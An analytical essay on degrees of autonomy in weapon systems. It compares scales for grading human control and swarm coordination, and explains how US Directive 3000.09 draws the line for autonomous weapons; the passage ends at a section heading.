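# Degrees of autonomy in weapons and the growth of cooperation between machines in war

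## What autonomy in a weapon means

Autonomy in a weapon is its ability to carry out some part of an attack without a person's input. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, begins its history of autonomy with the Zaunkönig (Wren), a German torpedo of the Second World War. After launch from a submarine, the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The crew had already found the ship and decided to sink it, so the torpedo only corrected their aim. With most guided weapons since then, people have still chosen the target. The dispute over autonomous weapons is about machines that also make that choice.

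### The steps of an attack

Militaries call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. The US Air Force counts six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The sequence can be quick. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from the invasion of Iraq, when Saddam Hussein supposedly appeared in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater.

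Finding means searching an area for possible targets. A soldier can do it by watching video from a drone, and software can do it by checking the same video for shapes that resemble vehicles. Fixing means working out exactly where the object is, and tracking means following it as it moves. A person with a map and binoculars can do both, as can a radar connected to a computer. Targeting means choosing a weapon and deciding to use it on this particular object. A commander usually makes that decision, though software can rank the possible targets or, in some weapons, select one itself. Engaging means firing the weapon, which a person or a machine can do, and the weapon may then steer itself to the target. Assessing means checking the result, usually by having a person or a program review more video.

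In practice, people and machines share most steps. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot shooting at an aircraft too far away to see. A computer identifies the aircraft, mostly from radar data, and the pilot has no image of it. The pilot considers its altitude, speed and friend-or-foe signal, along with the general situation, and decides whether to fire. The missile may then fly to a point in space, turn on its own sensor and home in on whatever fits its settings, and the pilot cannot call it back. The pilot still chooses the target, by firing at a moment and in a direction that leave only the intended aircraft in the missile's field of view.

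So the question "is this weapon autonomous?" has no answer until one adds "at which step?"

### In, on and out of the loop

A person and a machine can relate in three ways at any single step. With a human *in* the loop, the machine waits until a person approves. The pilot's missile is an example, since it doesn't launch until the pilot decides to shoot at the other aircraft.

With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, can work this way. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on such weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that an operator facing too many incoming missiles can switch on an algorithm that picks and hits them. Scharre and Horowitz concede that such engagements can end too quickly for the supervisor to stop a mistaken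 shot, and that he or she may only be able to prevent the next one.

When a human is *out of* the loop, nobody can interrupt the attack. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, an expendable flying weapon that waits over an area for a target. It flies a search pattern and dives on any radar that meets its criteria. The people who launch it know that it will hit a radar, and roughly where, but not which one.

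These labels describe ways of operating, and one weapon can operate in several. The Phalanx changes category when its operator flips the switch. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that move back and forth. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the idea of the loop suited simple, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. That seems right for a headquarters where a dozen programs feed one decision. For a single weapon, the loop still specifies what a person has to do before the weapon strikes. But it is a description, not a rule, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that US policy requires a human in the loop.

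### What autonomy is not

A weapon can be autonomous without being sophisticated, though people often use "autonomous" to mean "clever". Boulanin gives the example of a landmine, which detonates if the weight on it falls between two values. No person approves the explosion, and none can stop it. The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, is far more sophisticated. Its software compares possible courses and finds the quickest and most energy-efficient approach to its target, but a person picks the target. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) makes the same point with a toaster, which is about as simple as a mine and equally unsupervised, but differs from it in its task.

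A weapon's range and destructive power are also distinct from its autonomy. A cruise missile can fly for several hours and destroy a building, yet go only to the spot that its planners entered. But range can affect autonomy indirectly, as Scharre and Horowitz show by comparing the US HARM missile with the Harpy, both of which home in on radar signals. The HARM flies up to 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A crew has to fire it at a radar they already know about, or they waste it. The Harpy covers up to 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search. Its sensor and software need not be any better than the HARM's. The extra time allows a crew to launch it with no particular radar in mind and leave the machine to select the target.

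Some critics draw the line elsewhere. They say that a missile whose sensor recognises only a class of object is already selecting its target when it locks on. Scharre and Horowitz reply that on this reading autonomous weapons have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and there is nothing new to discuss. The reply is fair, but it makes the line depend partly on how crews use a weapon, which nobody can determine from the hardware alone. Horowitz himself pointed out to Schneider that a radar-homing missile will hit its target radar even if the radar is on top of a school.

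### Why "select and engage"

Boulanin sorts the things a weapon system might do by itself into five groups: moving, maintaining itself (refuelling, detecting faults), working with other machines or people, gathering intelligence, and using force. Diplomats and experts have worried mostly about the last two, and above all about two functions involved in using force, selecting a target and engaging it. The usual US definition of an autonomous weapon system and that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) are both based on these two functions. A weapon is autonomous in this sense if, once someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected.

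The ICRC explains in *Autonomous weapons* that a weapon that selects its own targets reacts to its surroundings using a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. Its user therefore does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. This leaves less information for anyone who has to judge beforehand whether an attack is lawful, or answer for it afterwards. Automating other functions does not have quite this effect. If software handles the take-off, for example, a person can still know what the drone is going to hit.

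By the same reasoning, a weapon that flies its own route is not autonomous in this sense, just as a self-driving car may plan every turn to a destination its passenger has chosen. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports on long-range Russian drones that can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images of the terrain. This makes them harder to lead astray, but it does not by itself mean that they select their own targets. Boulanin cautions that better navigation can still make a weapon more dangerous, and that the underlying technology may later be used for targeting.

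### Radio links and jamming

A major reason to move decisions on board is that radio signals are vulnerable. A typical drone relies on a link that carries the operator's commands up and video down, and on satellite signals such as GPS that tell it where it is. An enemy can jam both by transmitting on the same frequencies so that the receiver can't make out the message, or spoof them by sending a false signal that the drone accepts as genuine. Depending on their programming, some jammed drones fly on, and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. A Ukrainian officer told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that the officer's unit can keep drones of the second kind circling until they run out of fuel by switching its jammer on and off.

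More autonomy is only one answer to jamming. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives off no signal to jam and leaves the pilot in full control. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Another answer is terminal guidance, software that steers the weapon through the last part of its flight to a target already chosen. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that drone pilots in Ukraine still fly by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and take over for the final stretch. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn) gives the example of the Ukrainian TFL-1, which carries on if the link fails after a person has picked the target.

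This limited kind of autonomy seems to make strikes much more successful, even though it does not require the machine to choose anything. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in drones, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

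In the CNAS presentation, the case for letting a jammed weapon select its own target is fairly narrow. It arises when the link is gone completely and the target moves. A person can approve a new target over a link no better than a 1990s dial-up modem, and a drone with no link can still strike a fixed target that someone approved in advance.

Kyiv may have seen something close to this. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) interprets a 2 December statement by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, as meaning that jamming had forced Russian Shahed drones to select targets with their on-board systems. But his post, also quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, refers only to an autonomous guidance system, which could equally describe a drone that uses images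 to navigate to a place someone chose before launch.

### Acting alone and acting together

How much a weapon does without a person is a separate question from how far it coordinates with other machines. In machine-to-machine collaboration, machines exchange data and adjust their actions to one another without a person relaying each message. Boulanin accordingly classifies swarming under working with others, separately from the use of force, and distinguishes autonomy within one machine from autonomy spread across a network.

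Autonomy and cooperation can each exist without the other. A remotely piloted drone has no autonomy in choosing targets, but it can feed what it sees into Delta, a Ukrainian defence ministry system that gives many units the same picture of the battlefield. The Harpy chooses which radar to attack and needs no contact with any other weapon. According to the CSIS study, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. People steered the machines by remote control and coordinated the attack themselves. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, similarly points out that "swarm" in current use mostly means one operator directing several machines through software.

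### Two claims about the future

One claim analysts make about the future of these weapons is that machines will take over one function at a time, such as navigation or the last kilometre of flight, with no sudden jump from piloted drones to machines that hunt for targets by themselves. But as the HARM and the Harpy show, a modest technical difference can shift the choice of target from a person to a machine, which may be legally significant.

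The other claim is that large coordinated swarms would add something that today's drones lack, no matter how many an army launches. "Swarm" here means a group whose members share information about the situation and divide the work among themselves. RUSI reports that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and quotes a Ukrainian specialist who calls the combat swarm "the holy grail". This claim is harder to test than the first because such swarms largely do not exist yet.

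The evidence comes in four kinds, each with limits. Surveys of existing weapons, such as the SIPRI data set behind Boulanin's primer, record what designs can do, but crews sometimes use them differently. Combat reports are closer to actual use, but they often come from one of the warring sides, and a witness who sees a drone hit a truck cannot see whether a person or a program picked the truck. Trials let observers look inside the system, but the organisers decide how hard the opposition tries. In one trial, described in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), Australian, US and British soldiers programmed swarms that picked out targets in English woodland on their own. Mathematical models can deal with swarms larger than any that exist, but their results depend on the modeller's assumptions, for instance about how well the machines stay in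 touch under jamming.

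## Scales for grading single weapons and groups of machines

Since the 1970s engineers, and later lawyers, have tried to put a number on how much a machine does without a person. Their scales measure different things, so the same weapon can come out near the top of one and near the bottom of another. An invented example helps to show why. Suppose an army has a small loitering munition that can fly for 20 minutes, with a camera, a radio link and software that recognises vehicles. Its crew can use it in four ways:

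- *Piloted*: an operator watches the video and flies the munition by hand until it hits.
- *Guided*: the operator flies it for 19 minutes and picks a vehicle on the screen, and terminal guidance steers it for the last minute.
- *Supervised*: the munition searches an area alone and selects a vehicle that fits its settings. It then dives unless the operator, who is watching, vetoes the attack within ten seconds.
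- *Unlinked*: the munition makes the same search and the same selection with no radio link, so nobody can veto anything.

### Ten levels, and a chart for drones

Most later scales build on the one in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which is about remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms rather than weapons. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) lists the scale's ten levels. At level 1 the operator does everything. The computer offers some options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests just one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always reports to the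 operator afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the operator.

Three of the four uses are easy to place. The piloted munition is at level 1, the supervised one at level 6 and the unlinked one at level 10. The guided munition is harder to place because the scale describes how a person and a computer share one decision, and an attack contains several. The operator picks the target without help, which is level 1, but the software steers for the last minute without anyone's approval, which is at least level 7. Averaging the two numbers would give level 4, where the computer suggests a single action, and that doesn't happen in the guided use.

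Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory made a chart specifically for drones. He cared about how well a drone does its job without an operator overseeing it from moment to moment. In the version that Atyabi and colleagues summarise, a radio-controlled drone is at level 0, one that flies a pre-planned mission is at level 1, and one that switches between ready-made plans as the situation changes is at level 2. Levels 3 to 5 add the ability to cope with faults and unexpected events. Levels 6 to 9 cover coordination between several drones.

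The chart measures autonomy and cooperation on one scale, although a weapon can have either without the other. A munition that hunts alone can't be graded above level 5, however little its crew does. The piloted use is at level 0. The guided use is at level 0 until the last minute, then at about level 1. The supervised and unlinked uses are both at about level 2 because their software is identical and the chart grades what the drone can do, regardless of whether anyone could stop it.

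### Three axes instead of one

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) grades a machine on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its surroundings, and its independence from people. Huang, Messina and Albus argue that counting human involvement is not enough, because a washing machine needs no help during a wash, but nobody would call it highly autonomous. The framework came out of 17 workshops, beginning in 2003, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored for people who build, buy and use unmanned vehicles.

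The group suggested scoring the surroundings by dividing the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would be correct. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every move is correct and the ratio is 1. The ratio rises as the number of correct moves falls, and is infinite if there are none. Huang and colleagues noticed that a robot crossing a bridge may also have a ratio of 1, even though a bridge barely wider than the robot is much harder to cross than a field. They therefore proposed grading the difficulty of each correct move as well.

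The scale for human independence runs from 0 to 10, and the grade depends partly on the share of the mission a person spends interacting with the machine. Level 0 is remote control. The share is 66 to 95 percent at levels 1 to 3, 36 to 65 percent at levels 4 to 6, and 6 to 35 percent at levels 7 to 9. It approaches zero at level 10. The operator of the guided munition flies it for 19 minutes out of 20, or 95 percent, which puts it at levels 1 to 3. The operator of the supervised munition might spend two minutes, or 10 percent, giving it instructions, which puts it at levels 7 to 9.

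But this operator also watches the screen for the whole flight. Huang and colleagues mention that one could split interaction time into parts, including monitoring time, but leave the details for later. If watching counts as interaction, the figure for the supervised munition is 100 percent, the same as for the piloted one. The same weapon then drops from near the top of the scale to the bottom.

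Combining the grades causes more trouble. In one illustration, a subtask has scores of 6 and 8 on two measures, with weights of 1 and 1.2, and its combined score is

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

The weights add up to 2.2, so dividing by the number of measures would turn two perfect scores of 10 into an 11 on a scale that ends at 10. Dividing by 2.2 instead would give about 7.1 for the original subtask. The group listed whether weights should add up to a fixed number as one of its open problems. It also warned that an average can hide a weakness. If a machine has clever tactics but poor perception, the lower of the two scores is the better guide to what it can do.

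Adding up the three axes to get a single grade would give a machine with 5 on every axis the same total as one with 2 for its mission, 5 for its surroundings and 8 for independence. The working group generally agreed that a single number was too simple. The framework also may not cover the example at all, because its definition of an unmanned system includes unattended munitions but excludes missiles, and a loitering munition is a bit of both.

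### Levels of human control

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, turned the question round and graded the person's part. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, recast autonomy as levels of human supervision, and Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, gave a verdict on each of five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Sharkey considers this ideal.
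2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them. This could be acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it. Unacceptable.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. Unacceptable.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without a person. Unacceptable.

Sharkey rejects the third of these, even though a human is in the loop, because of how people think. Besides slow, deliberate thinking, people have a fast, automatic kind that tends to accept whatever is suggested and ignore what might be missing. Someone thinking fast may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion automation bias. Sharkey cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with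 an interface for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when it was wrong. For the short veto, Sharkey's example is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew.

The evidence shows that approving a choice is weaker control than making one, but one experiment on one interface can't establish that approval is always worthless. A person with ten minutes and a second source of video has more time and information than one with ten seconds. The US government opposes the kind of rules Sharkey wants but accepts part of the point. Its delegation to the UN talks told other states that an operator who presses the approval button by reflex exercises little if any judgment (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh 2020, *Regulating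 human control over autonomous systems*).

Sharkey's scale also has no level for a person who chooses a target without a program's help but in poor conditions. Its ideal level requires the person to have a full picture of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack. An operator who flies a piloted munition through smoke and must choose a vehicle from two seconds of blurred video meets none of these conditions. The other four levels do not fit either, because no program has selected anything.

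### The munition on four scales

For piloted and guided munitions, the grades in the table below rest on the favourable assumption that the operator had time to think. All the grades are judgements, and another grader could reasonably move some of them by a step.

| Use of the munition | Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | Clough's chart, 0 to 9 | ALFUS human independence, 0 to 10 | Sharkey, 1 to 5 |
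|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guided | 1 for choosing the target, at least 7 for the last minute | 0, then about 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Supervised | 6 | about 2 | 7 to 9, or 0 if watching counts | 4 |
| Unlinked | 10 | about 2 | 10 | 5 |

The scales differ most in how they grade the munition when it loses its radio link. Its level stays the same on Clough's chart. It rises from 6 to 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, although the size of the rise means little because the numbers only rank the levels. It moves one level on Sharkey's scale, and Sharkey rejects both levels.

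The two scales also treat terminal guidance differently. Sharkey's scale grades the piloted and guided uses the same because a person chooses the target in both. The ALFUS grade is slightly higher for the guided use, and would be much higher if the software took over earlier. If the operator picked a distant vehicle after five minutes and the munition flew itself for the remaining 15, the person would be busy for only 25 percent of the flight. Human independence would then be 7 to 9, the same as in the supervised use, where the machine chooses the target. A lawyer therefore can't determine who picked the target from an ALFUS grade alone.

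Atyabi and colleagues had a similar problem when they graded three imaginary undersea vehicles, one fully autonomous, one partly autonomous and one entirely under human control. A scale from the Draper Laboratory, a US research organisation, gave all three the same result because it measured what the vehicles could do, and a vehicle with a good link to a skilled operator can do as much as one that operates alone. The team concluded that none of the three scales they tried, including Clough's, clearly showed the differences between the vehicles.

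### Grading one function at a time

Some writers avoid the problem by not grading the whole weapon. Paul Scharre, in the 2015 CNAS presentation to a UN meeting, described three dimensions of autonomy: the relationship between person and machine, the machine's intelligence, and the task it performs, which he considered the most important. In the munition, each dimension can change almost independently of the others. Better recognition software makes the munition more intelligent, but in piloted use the operator still makes all the choices. Cutting the radio link during a supervised flight changes the relationship from a human on the loop to a human out of it. Switching from guided to supervised use gives the machine the new task of selecting the target.

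Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A typical precision-guided munition moves, sets off its charge and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person does the targeting. The Samsung SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun, finds targets automatically with motion detectors, but it doesn't fire by itself and stays where its owners put it.

This approach separates the guided munition from the supervised one because the targeting function passes from the person to the machine. It also counts the piloted munition as having an autonomous function if its charge goes off on impact, though this raises no concern. The drawback is that each weapon gets a profile instead of a rank. A ministry comparing 50 weapons would have 50 profiles and still have to choose which function to sort them by.

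### Judging a weapon from outside

All these methods require the grader to know how the weapon works and what its crew intended. An enemy, or an investigator after a strike, usually doesn't. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes a way to estimate autonomy from behaviour alone. An observer would record the machine's actions, such as turns, as a string. A computer would compare that with a table of how people perform the same actions and count the changes needed to convert one string into the other. More changes would give a higher score, which Pittman maps to a five-level scale borrowed from the car industry.

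The result is only a minimum, because a machine may be capable of more than it does while being observed. A machine that flew exactly like a human pilot would get the lowest score. The proposal is also purely conceptual so far, and Pittman reports no field test. Each type of action on each type of vehicle would at first need its own table.

A deeper difficulty with weapons is that the guided, supervised and unlinked munitions all do the same thing in the last minute, so even a perfect record of their movements would give them the same score. The method might work better over a longer period, because a machine's search pattern could differ from a person's.

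### Whether numbered levels mislead

The strongest official criticism of autonomy levels came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, urged wider use of autonomy, more to extend what people can do than to replace them. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the board understood autonomy as automating a particular function within programmed limits. On that view, a vehicle as a whole has no level of autonomy. The board told the Pentagon to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and wanted a framework that shows which mental tasks go to the person, which go to the computer, and what designers give up by dividing them that way. Bradshaw and colleagues went further in 2013, arguing, in Pittman's paraphrase, that discrete levels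 are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst.

The munition supports the objection in two ways. In the guided use, it has one level for choosing the target and another for steering, so no single number describes both. Its level can also change during a flight. If the enemy jams the link ten minutes into a supervised search and the munition carries on, it goes from 6 to 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale without anyone deciding that it should. A catalogue label such as "supervised weapon" would then describe only the first ten minutes. The ALFUS group distinguished a machine's nominal level from its level at a given instant, but had not settled how to treat the second.

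Still, people who compare, test or regulate machines need some kind of ordered scale. Pittman cites earlier work that calls levels vital for comparing two or more systems. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment that varied how much of a control task the computer did, on the premise that intermediate levels might keep operators involved and aware of the situation. Researchers have to put the levels in order before they can run such a study. NIST's working group saw the variety of users as part of the problem, and Huang, Messina and colleagues write in *Autonomy Measures for Robots* that measures of autonomy have to "encompass many dimensions and serve many audiences".

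Law may need such scales most urgently, because a legal rule has to specify how much human control is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, propose a rule based on a slightly altered version of Sharkey's levels. Every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2 unless states agreed on an exception. Level 3, where a human approves the program's choice, might be enough if the communications link was poor and either planners had chosen the targets in advance or the setting was highly predictable, such as the high seas. Level 4, where a human supervises and can veto, might be enough for purely defensive weapons that shoot at objects, such as the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome. They would rule out level 5 unless the limits on time and area were so tight that each targeting decision could reliably be traced to a person.

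Under this rule the piloted and guided munitions would pass. The supervised one would fail because it isn't defensive, and the unlinked one would almost certainly fail too, since civilians can walk into a search area after launch. The levels must be in order for "at least level 2" to mean anything. But they grade only the selection and engagement of targets, and the rule applies them to particular uses as well as to types of weapon, so the board's objection to scoring a whole machine largely doesn't apply. A number is useful if the function and way of operating are stated with it, but tends to mislead otherwise.

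### Four steps for groups

Groups of machines need their own scale. A simple one has four steps, based on where coordination happens. Suppose the crew now has ten of the munitions.

At the lowest step, ten pilots fly one munition each and share what they see, for example on a shared map such as Ukraine's Delta system. The machines supply data, and the pilots agree who goes where. If one pilot loses contact, the other nine carry on. If the shared map fails, the pilots can still fly, but they may all attack the same vehicle.

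The next level is the one-operator group, in which one person gives instructions to a control station and its software turns them into routes and tasks for all ten munitions. This saves a great deal of labour, but coordination now depends on the station and its links. If the enemy destroys or jams them, each munition can do only what its own programming allows.

In a leader-and-follower group, one munition carries the plan and the other nine adjust to it. The group may need only one good link to the operator, or none. But the group depends on its leader, so the followers need a rule for replacing the leader if it crashes.

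The top level is a distributed swarm, in which all ten munitions share a picture of the situation and divide the tasks among themselves, with no central controller or fixed leader. If one is lost, the other nine divide up its work. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, explain that the members do this by regularly synchronising their information and deciding together what to do next. Large data centres already use this method to keep running when individual computers fail, but it is harder for drones because their radio links are unreliable. Bates and Quick add that better artificial intelligence won't produce a swarm by itself, because clever drones can still get in each other's way if they have different pictures of the battlefield.

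None of these steps determines who picks the targets, and the steps can overlap. For example, an operator might steer the leader of a leader-and-follower group, which would make it a one-operator group as well.

*Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes finer distinctions by grading a group on five functions, drawn from how people work together: splitting the mission into tasks, checking who can do what, allocating the tasks, putting them in order, and reallocating them when something changes. Each function gets a 1 if a human is in the loop, a 2 if a human is on the loop, and a 3 if a human is out of the loop. That makes 3⁵, or 243, possible grades.

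In their worked example, a pilot at a ground station splits up the mission and checks which vehicle suits which task, so both functions get a 1. The vehicles then allocate the tasks by holding an auction among themselves and put them in order without a central controller, so both of these functions get a 3. If new tasks come up, the vehicles take them on while the pilot monitors, which gets a 2. This group is hard to place on the four-step scale because one person directs it, as in a one-operator group, but the vehicles allocate the work as a distributed swarm would. The five-part grade describes the group exactly but, like the profiles of single weapons, can't always be used to rank two groups, for instance when one splits up its own mission and the other allocates its own tasks.

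The ALFUS framework also grades collaboration, partly by how many communication channels the machines have, how many types of data they exchange and how often they exchange them. These measures seem a poor guide to collaboration, because ten munitions that sent constant video to one control station would score well on them even if the station made every decision.

### What counts as a swarm

Arms companies, ministries and journalists use "swarm" for any of the top three steps, and sometimes for any large number of drones. Bates and Quick use it only for the last step. They wrote in August 2025 that they had interviewed at least a hundred specialists over three years and seen no evidence of true swarming anywhere. They exclude both a hundred drones under one operator and drones that follow a leader. They illustrate the difference with an imagined battle between two forces of 500 drones each,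 where only one force can reorganise itself when the situation changes.

Bates and Quick complain mostly about purchasing. They argue that officials who hear "swarm" picture a colony of ants, then buy a group of drones that fails when its control station does. They want the Pentagon to ask explicitly for distributed software that works without a connection to a remote data centre. Bates is the founder and chief executive of Cachai, a start-up that licenses such software, so the article defines a swarm by what her company sells. The distinction is still valid, because a group that survives the loss of any member is different from one that depends on a single station. But her commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the claim that nobody has come close. The definition is demanding and also somewhat vague, since Bates and Quick expect a swarm to be overwhelming in scale but don't say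 how many drones that takes.

In the 2026 RUSI commentary, Robert Tollast takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks "swarm" realistically means the one-operator group, which he calls "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation. He worries that armies will wait for collective intelligence and miss what they could have now. One team with a planning app can already prepare a long-range attack by dozens of drones much faster than separate crews could. Even without full autonomy, he says, it isn't technically difficult to make such drones change course or turn back when they meet jamming.

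The two sides disagree more about what "swarming" means than about the facts. Both dismiss drone light shows, which Tollast notes are entirely pre-programmed. He also uses the word in the stricter sense when he discusses what Ukraine lacks, to mean collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations by themselves. The two sides' advice to buyers is compatible too, since an army could buy groups controlled by one operator now while funding work on distributed software. In news reports and company announcements, Tollast's looser meaning is the safer one to assume unless the text explains how the machines divide the work among themselves.

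## Where governments draw the line

A scale of autonomy can have ten levels, but a rule about weapons usually needs one line, separating weapons that require special permission from ordinary ones. The US Department of Defense drew such a line in Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised the text in January 2023. Horowitz calls the original the world's first policy on autonomous weapons.

### Three American categories

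The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may search for possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself on the final approach, as long as the operator chooses the target. An autonomous weapon can also select targets itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable.

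Missiles that lock on to a target after launch can also count as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the missile sensor's view when it switches on.

The previous section described four uses of the loitering munition. Under the directive, the guided use is semi-autonomous, the supervised use is operator-supervised and the unlinked use is autonomous with no supervision. The piloted use probably falls outside the directive, which doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand. It also doesn't apply to unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons or mines.

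### Reviews, exemptions and a waiver

The directive bans no type of weapon. It mainly requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, on top of the checks that every weapon goes through. The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering must approve a weapon before formal development, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer. The same group must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

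At the first review, the officials look at the design and the plans. They check, for example, whether the weapon can keep an attack within the time and area the commander intends, whether the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and whether lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. By the second review, testers must have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against possible enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

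Four kinds of weapon skip these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that nobody intends to use autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that shoot only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a device that disables a drone's electronics

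The Phalanx gun is exempt because it is purely defensive. The supervised munition isn't exempt, because it goes looking for vehicles.

A weapon that has passed review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. Research, prototypes and experiments do not need review, as Horowitz stresses. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for "urgent military need", and the directive does not specify how urgent the need must be.

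The 2023 revision changed little of this. Breaking Defense reported that it lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 by adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon under the directive, whether or not it is exempt from review, must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz says the omission was deliberate. He mentions one exception in US policy, for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using them.

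Horowitz defines human judgment as an informed decision that a person makes before the use of force. He imagines an uncrewed combat aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. It would fire at bombers as it identified them, with no one approving each shot. The human judgment would be the commander's decision to send it, made after tests had shown that it could recognise the right aircraft. An autonomous tank would need much closer oversight, because it could meet a much wider range of situations and targets. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly where the battlefield is "cleaner".

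The phrase has no formal definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, Just Security, July 2026) reports that the US mission to the UN described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, since the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. In the bomber example, the commander's decision may come hours before the shot and cover every aircraft of a kind. If that is enough judgment, almost any considered order would qualify, so the phrase rules out very little by itself. Most of the constraint then comes from the testing and the reviews. In one respect, though, the standard is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, because approval by reflex would not satisfy it.

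### The Red Cross, Britain and the UN expert group

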